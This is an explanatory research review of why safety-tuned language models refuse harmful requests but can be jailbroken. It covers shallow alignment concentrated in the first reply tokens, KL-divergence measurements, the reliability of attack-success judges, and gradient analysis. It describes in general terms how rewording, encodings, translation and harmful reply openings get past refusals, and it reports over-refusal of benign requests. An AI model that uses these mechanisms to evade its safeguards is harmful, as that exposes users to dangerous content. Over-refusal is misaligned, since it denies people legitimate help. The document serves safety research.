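# Why safety-tuned language models respond differently to benign and jailbreak prompts

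## What happens between a request and the first words of a reply?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these networks into chat assistants by training them further to follow instructions and to decline requests that could help someone do harm. Training a model to decline such requests is called safety tuning. A safety-tuned model answers ordinary questions and refuses openly harmful ones, usually with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", here called a refusal opening. But the same model sometimes answers a harmful request it has just refused if the user rewords it or adds other text around it. Users began sharing such rewordings soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations of why they work.

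A benign prompt is a request that the model ought to answer, even if it sounds dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a Linux process, that is, stop a running program. A plain harmful prompt states a harmful request directly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example, "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" A jailbreak prompt is an altered version of such a request. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to a prompt P that the model was trained to refuse.

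### One token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. For a prompt x and a reply y of T tokens, the probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

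$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model's probability distribution, θ is its adjustable weights, and y with the subscript "<t" is all the reply tokens before position t. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. For example, a reply that starts with "I cannot" is likely to continue with an explanation of the refusal, while one that starts with "Here are the" is likely to continue with a list.

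A chat assistant works the same way, except that the software puts special markers around each message to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or the assistant. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the first token of the reply comes right after it.

Software can pick the most probable token every time, but many systems draw each token at random according to the probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful prompts to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, 100 times each at an ordinary sampling setting. An automatic judge had counted none of these prompts as answered in their baseline run, but over the 100 tries it found at least one harmful answer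 for half of them.

### From base model to safety-tuned model

In pretraining, developers train a network on very large text collections only to predict the next token. The resulting base model continues text without treating it as a request. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might carry on with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning teaches the model to reply. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes safety tuning as a third stage, after pretraining and instruction tuning.

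In practice the last two stages are combined. One example is Olmo 3, a model family whose full training recipe was published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter stages on selected data. Supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning followed. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and everything afterwards about nine. The instruction-following version had no separate safety stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses that version's data, lists safety examples within the general training sets. One safety collection, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of some 2.1 million supervised examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs.

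**Supervised tuning** trains the model to imitate example replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes small, as a sum over token positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

D is a set of prompts with model replies, and 𝔼 means the average over D. For safety tuning, x is a harmful request and y a refusal. If the model gives the first token of that refusal a probability of 0.05, the token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. At a probability of 0.98, it adds only about 0.02, so there is little left to learn at that position.

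**Preference optimisation** uses pairs of replies to one prompt, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. On a harmful request the refusal is normally the preferred one, on a benign request the helpful answer. The best-known version, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

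The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, and g(y) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a reply has become since then. At the start, g is 0 for both replies and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as g rises for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the tuned model close to the reference model.

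**Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own replies and scores them. The score r often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons of replies. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from the reference model. Lambert points out that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, although people loosely call it the base model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case, used such a penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes penalizing departures from the supervised model at each token to keep the system from over-exploiting flaws in the reward model.

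Rafailov and colleagues also give the exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A finite reward can therefore make a reply very rare but cannot reduce its probability to zero.

### KL divergence, with invented numbers

The penalty term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

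$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows when P puts a lot of probability where Q puts little. It can be used to penalise drift during training and to measure it afterwards. Qi and colleagues compare a tuned model (P) with its base model (Q) at each token position. They use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety tuning that mainly changes the first few positions.

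Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, by refusing or by answering. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Request | Base model (refuse / answer) | Tuned model (refuse / answer) | Divergence of tuned from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.02 | about 2.84 nats |
| Benign | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.98 | about 0.004 nats |

For the harmful request, the sum is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.95), or 2.916 − 0.077. For the benign request, it is 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99), or 0.0139 − 0.0099. The sum depends on the order of the two models, and swapping P and Q gives 3.52 nats for the harmful request.

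If the base model were the reference, the reward would have to raise the odds of refusing the harmful request from 1:19 to 49:1, leaving a 2 per cent chance of an answer. That is an increase by a factor of 931. Since ln 931 is about 6.84, a reward gap of 6.84β between the two openings is enough to produce it.

In the benign row, tuning has doubled the refusal rate, but the divergence barely reflects this increase. Checking whether a model refuses prompts it should answer therefore requires counting refusals.

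### Counting refusals and jailbreaks

Refusing a benign prompt is called over-refusal. Early chat models were notorious for it, and Lambert reproduces a reply that declines to help "harm" a Linux process. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), over-refusal usually arises when developers strengthen safety tuning to catch more harmful prompts and the model begins to reject harmless ones that share words with them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models, whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. The model with the highest over-refusal rate still gave unsafe replies to 11.70% of toxic prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both measures. Strengthening one model's safety training may well reduce harmful compliance and increase over-refusal,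 but this trade-off does not predict how different models compare.

For jailbreaks the standard figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully under a given kind of attack. The usual formula, as Nguyen and colleagues write it, counts a request as a success if any of up to K attempts passes the judge:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t\le K_i : J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

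Here n is the number of requests, K_i (at most K) is the number of attempts on request q_i, and J is the judge's verdict on reply y_it, with 1 for success. The number of attempts matters a great deal, because an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

The verdict J can come from people. Wei and colleagues sorted replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. But large experiments produce thousands of replies, so most rely on automatic judges. The crudest judge searches for refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. Others are classifiers trained to recognise harmful answers, or general language models instructed to give a verdict. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) splits the verdict into parts with a rubric. The judge decides whether the reply refuses, then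 rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply scores (c + s − 2)/8. Ratings of 4 and 3 therefore give 0.625, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues use.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into less common languages, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge using the StrongREJECT rubric gave 2.7%. They found that 31 of 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, had only translated the request back into English. The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT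 judge gave it 64% and 36%, respectively.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the better judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels and found that the best agreed with people on 92.3% of one data set and 95.2% of another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the judges it tested did only slightly better than chance on average. Part of the gap arises because the annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. They also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if its content was wrong, whereas the StrongREJECT rubric requires convincing detail. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the judge and the number of attempts are reported with it, and a small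 difference between two attacks may not be meaningful.

### Looking inside the network

To find out why a model replies as it does, researchers also examine the numbers inside it. The network is a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer takes in a long list of numbers, combines it with information from earlier positions and passes an updated list to the next layer. These lists are called activations. A list of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed list v of n numbers. Multiplying the activations h by v entry by entry and adding up the products measures how far h extends along v. A linear probe is a simple classifier built on this operation. Researchers collect activations from two groups of prompts, such as harmful and benign ones, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one group and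 negative for the other. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain the distinction, but the model may not use it in choosing its reply. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the reply changes.

### The same request in two wordings

Wei and colleagues put their question about the stop sign to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of 2023. Both refused, but each answered a modified version. For GPT-4, the modification added instructions about the form of the reply. Wei and colleagues explain this result by competing objectives, meaning that the training to follow instructions conflicted with the training to refuse. For Claude, the modification put the question into an unusual encoding. Here they suggest mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model could read the encoding but its safety training had never covered it. The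 content of the request was the same in both cases, and the on-topic answers show that the models had processed it correctly. Yet something in the wording changed the first tokens of the reply from a refusal to an answer.

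## How does safety tuning change the opening of a reply?

Safety-tuned models open their refusals with a few stock phrases. Qi and colleagues (2024, published at ICLR 2025) gave two chat models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a test set that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues used this pattern as the starting point for their argument that safety alignment is shallow.

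The openings also vary little from one harmful request to another. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 requests from another collection, AdvBench, and examined its refusals. All of them began with "I". 96% opened with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize". Gu and colleagues call the first few tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens" because they expect them to set off the rest of it. They then gave the model jailbreak versions of the requests while running four existing defences. Nearly all the refusals still began with "I", but the next words varied with the defence. "I apologize" made up 4% of openings under one defence and 70% under another. These percentages cover only replies in which the model refused, so they don't measure how often it refused.

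A sampled reply doesn't show how probable each token was, so other researchers have looked at the probabilities directly. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying chat systems, gives average first-token probabilities for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On harmful requests, "I" averaged 0.95. On harmless requests, the leading token was "Here", at only 0.26, with the rest spread over many alternatives. This makes sense, because refusals can start the same way whatever the request, while the opening of an answer depends on the question.

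The gap in refusal-token probability between harmful and harmless prompts is wide enough to serve as a quick test for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists the tokens that usually begin a refusal in each model family and adds up their probabilities at the first position of the reply. For the small model Gemma 2B IT, a score based on this sum separated 128 harmful instructions from 128 harmless ones. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses a similar sum to detect toxic prompts, and adds that the gap can be large even when a refusal opening is improbable for both kinds of prompt. A model about to answer a harmful request may therefore still give "Sorry" a higher probability than it would on a benign one. The choice of tokens depends on the model, because "I" can begin a helpful sentence as easily as a refusal and indicates refusal only in models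 that seldom start their answers with it.

### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

If tuned models differ from base models mainly in how they begin a reply, a base model made to begin with a refusal should behave much like a tuned one. Qi and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. They started the reply with the opening words of a refusal, let the base model generate the rest, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the reply was harmful.

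| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the tuned versions gave harmful replies in 0% of cases for Llama 2 and 2.1% for Gemma. The base models came close to those rates when given the longest opening. The wording also matters, because a model can still answer after an apology alone but is much less likely to if the apology is followed by "but I cannot".

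Nobody had trained these base models to refuse, and the experiment changed only a few tokens in the text they were continuing, not their weights. Their ability to continue a refusal must therefore have come from pretraining, which is unsurprising, since people who write "I cannot" rarely then comply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the same ability through probabilities. The study paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to each successive token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high for both refusals and harmful answers. A base model can continue either kind of reply once the reply has started, so tuning can produce a complete refusal by changing little more than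 the start.

But Qi and colleagues supplied refusal openings only for harmful instructions, so their test could not show whether a base model given such an opening would still answer a benign prompt. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tried both kinds of request on the base version of Olmo-3-7B. They used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar language. With "I'm sorry" as the opening, the model tended to refuse both kinds, and could refuse even a harmless request about stopping a Python process.

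Another opening, which Wang and colleagues first picked because it improved the model's mathematical reasoning, made refusals on XSTest much more selective, and the model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of the unsafe prompts. With an opening that differed only in punctuation and spacing, it gave harmful replies to 42.4%. The base model could therefore distinguish safe from unsafe requests to some extent, but whether it did so depended on details of the first two or three tokens that mean nothing to a human reader.

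A model learns the body of a refusal in pretraining, and a refusal opening brings it out whether or not the request warrants it. Safety tuning has to make that opening likely on harmful requests and keep it unlikely on benign ones. Newer base models, however, may have seen assistants refuse during pretraining. The training data for Olmo 3's base model already contained synthetic reasoning traces and refusal text, and Wang and colleagues found that "I'm sorry" moved the model's activations towards those of the refusal text. A 2025 base model may therefore have learned how assistants refuse from such examples, whereas a 2023 base model had to rely more on ordinary human writing.

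### Comparing the two models token by token

Supplying an opening shows that changing the first few tokens would be enough, but not that developers' training made such a limited change. Qi and colleagues used KL divergence to test whether it did.

They first needed harmful answers to the 330 instructions, and obtained them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety tuning. They then gave a tuned model and its base model the same instruction x together with the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y. Each model produced a probability distribution for the token at position k, and the divergence between the two distributions gave one measurement. Next they added the answer's actual token at position k, whatever the models had predicted, and repeated the comparison at the following position. Averaged over N examples, the quantity is

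$$\overline{D}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

At k = 1 the models' input is only the request, and at k = 20 it also includes the first 19 tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the predictions of the tuned and untuned models diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. Far enough into a harmful answer, the tuned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety tuning.

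Qi and colleagues use an extreme case to explain how such a model can still look safe. Suppose tuning reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, but leaves the rest of the answer certain to follow if that token appears. The model will never give this answer to a plain harmful prompt, so a test with such prompts will find nothing wrong, even though tuning has changed only the first token's probability.

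The measurement's limits come mostly from its text, which consists of harmful answers that neither model wrote. The tuned model would rarely produce the first tokens of these answers by itself, so after the first position the curve describes it in a situation it seldom reaches on plain harmful prompts. The curve does not measure how the two models differ later in the tuned model's own refusals. It also cannot separate the effect of position from that of content, because each further position has one more harmful token before it. A fall at position 20 might come from the distance from the start or from the 19 harmful tokens already there.

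A high KL divergence shows that the tuned and base models' predictions differ, but it does not by itself show that refusal became more probable. The base models had also received neither safety tuning nor instruction tuning, so some of the early peak could reflect the general habits of a chat assistant. It is therefore important to know the result of the same comparison on ordinary requests.

### The same comparison on ordinary requests

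The idea that tuning changes rather little predates the work on refusals. *LIMA* (2023) proposed it as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for tuning. To test this, *LIMA* used just 1,000 prompts and replies in a consistent style.

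In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-Chat reply to 1,000 varied instructions, always taking the most probable token. They then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and among the top three at 92.2%. They call positions where the token fell outside the top three "shifted". They found similarly few shifted positions in two other pairs of models, one of them built on Mistral's base model.

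The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise a reply or set its tone, such as "However", "Here" and "To", and words of caution or refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted. The chat and base models diverged less as the reply went on, a pattern Qi and colleagues later found on harmful answers too. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five.

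Here the chat model itself wrote the text, which removes one of the doubts about the harmful-answer measurement. But the result also shows that early concentration is not specific to safety tuning. Wang and colleagues found an even sharper concentration in models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, where divergence from the base model peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. In Olmo-3-7B, this training raised the probability of one opening token from 0.14 to 0.65, and when the base model continued from the trained model's openings, it recovered the trained model's accuracy. Many kinds of tuning might therefore produce an early peak, so finding one on harmful requests is weak evidence that safety training in particular went wrong.

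The change that safety tuning makes may be unusually simple. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) took base Llama 2 models and altered only the last step of the network, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every token. They trained this matrix to imitate the chat model. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

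| Test | Base model | Base model with altered last step | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies (AdvBench) | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answers to school mathematics problems | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |

Changing the last step removed all the harmful replies but recovered only about half of the gain in mathematics. The altered model still solved mathematics problems, so it cannot have been refusing everything. The larger 13-billion-parameter model also gave 0% harmful replies, but it scored 55% on truthfulness, compared with the chat model's 71%. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the difference between the base and chat models was in the first ten or so tokens, where changing the last step removed nearly all of it. Differences in later tokens were harder to remove.

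A second comparison in the same experiments counts against the simplest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chen and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model tuned on LIMA's thousand examples of good assistant writing. It gave harmful replies to 84% of the AdvBench requests, more than the untuned base model did. The examples had not taught the model when to refuse, so some part of the training has to teach refusal, even if it may be simple to add.

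The hypothesis itself has changed since 2023. Critics, Lambert among them, have objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot of further training, which should not happen if the model already has the ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of the dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge". They replace them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with weights θ, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score when it can use the model:

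$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so they report the shortest programs they could find. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance from SmolLM3 or Olmo 3. Reaching a pretrained model's best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes, but later training shortened the programs dramatically. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the framework remains untested on refusal. The restated hypothesis also concerns only how much information tuning adds, which does not determine whether tuning alters every token of a reply or only the first.

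### Harmful and benign contexts side by side

Measurements on harmful answers and on ordinary replies come from different models and different texts, which makes it hard to compare their size. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured both in one experiment. At each position they counted "base-favoured tokens", meaning tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does:

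$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{\,v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\}$$

Their harmful contexts used HEx-PHI instructions and their benign ones came from Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions.

| Position in the reply | Harmful contexts | Benign contexts |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the sixteenth token on | 35 | 25 |

The count falls with position in both columns and is higher in harmful contexts throughout. On the harmful set, Bach and colleagues also report that KL divergence falls from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

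A high count of base-favoured tokens could mean that safety learning was incomplete or that tuning changed a lot. Bach and colleagues take the first view, treating these tokens as places where the base model's preferences have survived. But the tokens are by definition less probable in the tuned model than in the base model, so the second reading is just as plausible. It would also explain why the counts are highest at the start of the reply, where the divergence is highest too. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. The counts must also come from a shortlist of tokens, since Llama 3's vocabulary has more than 100,000 entries and any broad change in the probabilities would lower thousands of them.

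The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, but the tuned model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from the previous release, so some of the difference between them reflects Meta's changes between releases. This affects both columns of the table, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute counts than for the gap between harmful and benign contexts. The harmful contexts also included supplied text meant to get past a refusal, so they differed from the benign ones in more than the request. The counts of 45 and 30 support the view that tuning acts more strongly in harmful contexts, but they do not show how much of the extra effect comes from the request alone.

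*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing the base and safety-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the tuned version's own safe replies. The researchers measured how much more probability the tuned version gave each token than the base version did, averaged over all positions. The top ten tokens included "I", "'m", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", nearly all of which would fit into one stock refusal. Raising the scores of the top 50 tokens while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its replies cut the rate of harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. This confirms that a small set of tokens has a large effect on how safe the replies are. However, the researchers averaged over positions and raised the scores at every step, so their result does not show that the opening alone is responsible for the effect.

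### What "a few tokens deep" claims

In the title of Qi and colleagues' paper, depth means distance along the reply, not layers of the network. A change that appears at the first token may depend on processing in many layers, and the model has processed the whole request before it assigns probabilities to that token. A tuned model can therefore represent harm in detail and still have shallow safety alignment, as long as that representation mostly affects how the reply begins.

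Qi and colleagues claim only that safety tuning works "primarily" on the first tokens, and the later divergence is not zero. Even the 0.5 nats that Bach and colleagues report is sizeable, since it would be enough to turn even odds between two tokens into about 95 to 5. Qi and colleagues offer shallow alignment as a simple account of several weaknesses of safety-tuned models, and they explicitly leave room for weaknesses it does not explain.

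Most of the direct evidence comes from Llama 2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, all released in 2023 and 2024. The measurement requires the full probabilities of both the tuned model and its base model. Companies that keep their weights private rarely provide either, so outsiders can only observe how those models behave. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both refused much less often once a harmful reply was under way. This would be expected if their safety tuning were shallow too, though refusals dropped off later in the reply for Claude Sonnet 4 than for most of the other models tested.

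In some recent models, the divergence from an unaligned model does not peak at the first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a conversation before it decides how to respond. Its divergence from an unaligned counterpart spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a reasoning model for safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the reply on safety data and low on general data. In both cases the researchers set out to avoid a shallow result, so their models provide little evidence of how common shallow results are in models that companies release. They do show that a different training method can move or flatten the peak.

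## Why does training act mostly on the first tokens?

In safety training, the supervised loss has a term for every token of a refusal, and a reward model scores a reply only once it is complete. Neither objective singles out the first tokens, yet tuned and base models differ most there. Researchers have attributed this to the training examples, the reward, what base models can already predict, and how gradients behave in long sequences. If the examples or the reward are responsible, developers could change the result by changing them, but they may have less room to do so if the cause lies in how all language models learn.

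### Situations that training rarely covers

Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual methods act mostly on the first tokens because they rarely train the model on what to do after a harmful opening. In supervised tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, who do not naturally write the first half of a harmful answer and then refuse. The training set therefore contains no refusals that follow a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies itself. Once it has learned to refuse a request at once, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward almost never penalises it for continuing one. If a model refuses at the first token 99.9% of the time, only about 10 of every 10,000 sampled replies begin without a refusal.

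This explanation relies only on familiar features of training, but Qi and colleagues offer it briefly and do not test it separately. It fits preference training less well, because the rejected reply to a harmful request is often a complete harmful answer, so training also lowers the probabilities of that answer's later tokens. Models also often generalise beyond their training data, so a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests might have learned to stop partway through a harmful answer without training examples of doing so.

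### How much of the harm each token decides

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out the reinforcement-learning case mathematically. Suppose that a function Harm gives every complete reply a score from 0 to 1, and that training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y)\right] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

This is the usual reinforcement-learning objective with harm as a negative reward, the base model as the reference and λ in place of 1/β. A larger λ gives more weight to avoiding harm. For a fixed prompt x, Young defines three quantities:

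$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y)\mid x, y_{\le t}\right], \qquad \Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t^2\right]$$

The quantity h_t is the average harm of the replies the model would produce if it continued from the first t tokens. Δ_t is the change in h when token t is added. Since h at one position is the average of h over all possible next tokens, the changes average to zero, which makes the sequence of h values a martingale. I_t is the variance of Δ_t, which Young calls the harm information at position t. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the values of I_t add up to the total variance of harm.

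Training adjusts the network's weights along a gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the objective. Let u_t, the score function, be the gradient of ln π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}), which points in the direction that makes token t more probable. By a standard identity, the gradient of expected harm is the average of the product of Harm(y) and the sum of all the u_t. Harm(y) equals its average plus the sum of the changes Δ, so multiplying out pairs each change with each score.

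Most of these pairs average to zero. If the change comes before the score, it is already fixed when the model draws the later token, and the score averages to zero over the possible tokens. If the change comes after the score, the change averages to zero. Only pairs at the same position remain:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\text{Cov}\left(h_t,\,u_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

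The covariance measures how much expected harm and the score rise and fall together as the next token varies. If expected harm, h_t, is the same for every possible next token, the covariance is zero. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of opening tokens that fully determine the harm score, so positions beyond it contribute nothing to the harm gradient. For positions before it, the size of each contribution can grow no faster than the square root of I_t, provided the weights have a bounded influence on each token's probability.

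In a two-token example, the model refuses or complies at the first token, each with probability 0.5. A refusal is harmless, while compliance turns harmful at the second token with probability 0.9. Expected harm starts at 0.45, and the first token moves it by 0.45 in either direction, to 0 or 0.9, so the first token's harm information is 0.45², or 0.2025. After compliance, the second token moves expected harm from 0.9 to either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Only half of replies comply, so the second token contributes 0.045 on average. The two contributions add up to 0.2475, the total variance of harm.

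Now suppose earlier training has reduced the probability of compliance to 0.01 and changed nothing else. Each gradient in the table is the rate at which expected harm changes with the log-odds of one choice.

| Quantity | Compliance at 0.5 | Compliance at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm information, first token | 0.2025 | 0.0080 |
| Harm information, second token | 0.0450 | 0.0009 |
| Total variance of harm | 0.2475 | 0.0089 |
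| Gradient, first token | 0.2250 | 0.0089 |
| Gradient, second token | 0.0450 | 0.0009 |

At first, the gradient at the first token is five times as large as at the second. The gradient shrinks at every token once the model has learned to refuse. When compliance falls to 0.01, the gradient is down to about a twenty-fifth of its initial size at the first token and a fiftieth at the second. When the model does comply, its reply is still harmful nine times out of ten.

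*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) applies the same mathematics to reinforcement learning for robots, where P is the probability that a task will succeed given what the robot has done so far. Because the outcome is either success or failure, the remaining variance is P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when P is near 0 or 1. In a chat model, later tokens therefore get as little training signal when a reply is almost sure to be harmful as when it is almost sure to be safe.

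### Is harm really settled so early?

Young's explanation assumes that the opening of a reply determines most of its harm. The supplied-opening experiment by Qi and colleagues roughly tests this, because its harmfulness rates estimate h_t averaged over prompts. The base models' rates fell sharply when replies began with "I cannot" and further when they began with "I cannot fulfill", so expected harm drops substantially over a few tokens rather than all at once. These figures cover only replies that start with a refusal. The harm of a reply that starts by complying may remain undecided for much longer, because the reply can still turn out vague, wrong or harmless.

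The horizon also depends on the scoring method. A judge that only checks whether the model refused may have an early horizon. The StrongREJECT rubric rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so later tokens affect the score. Young also points out that a reward model's training may give it a harm horizon of its own, so the reward could stop varying before the real harm does.

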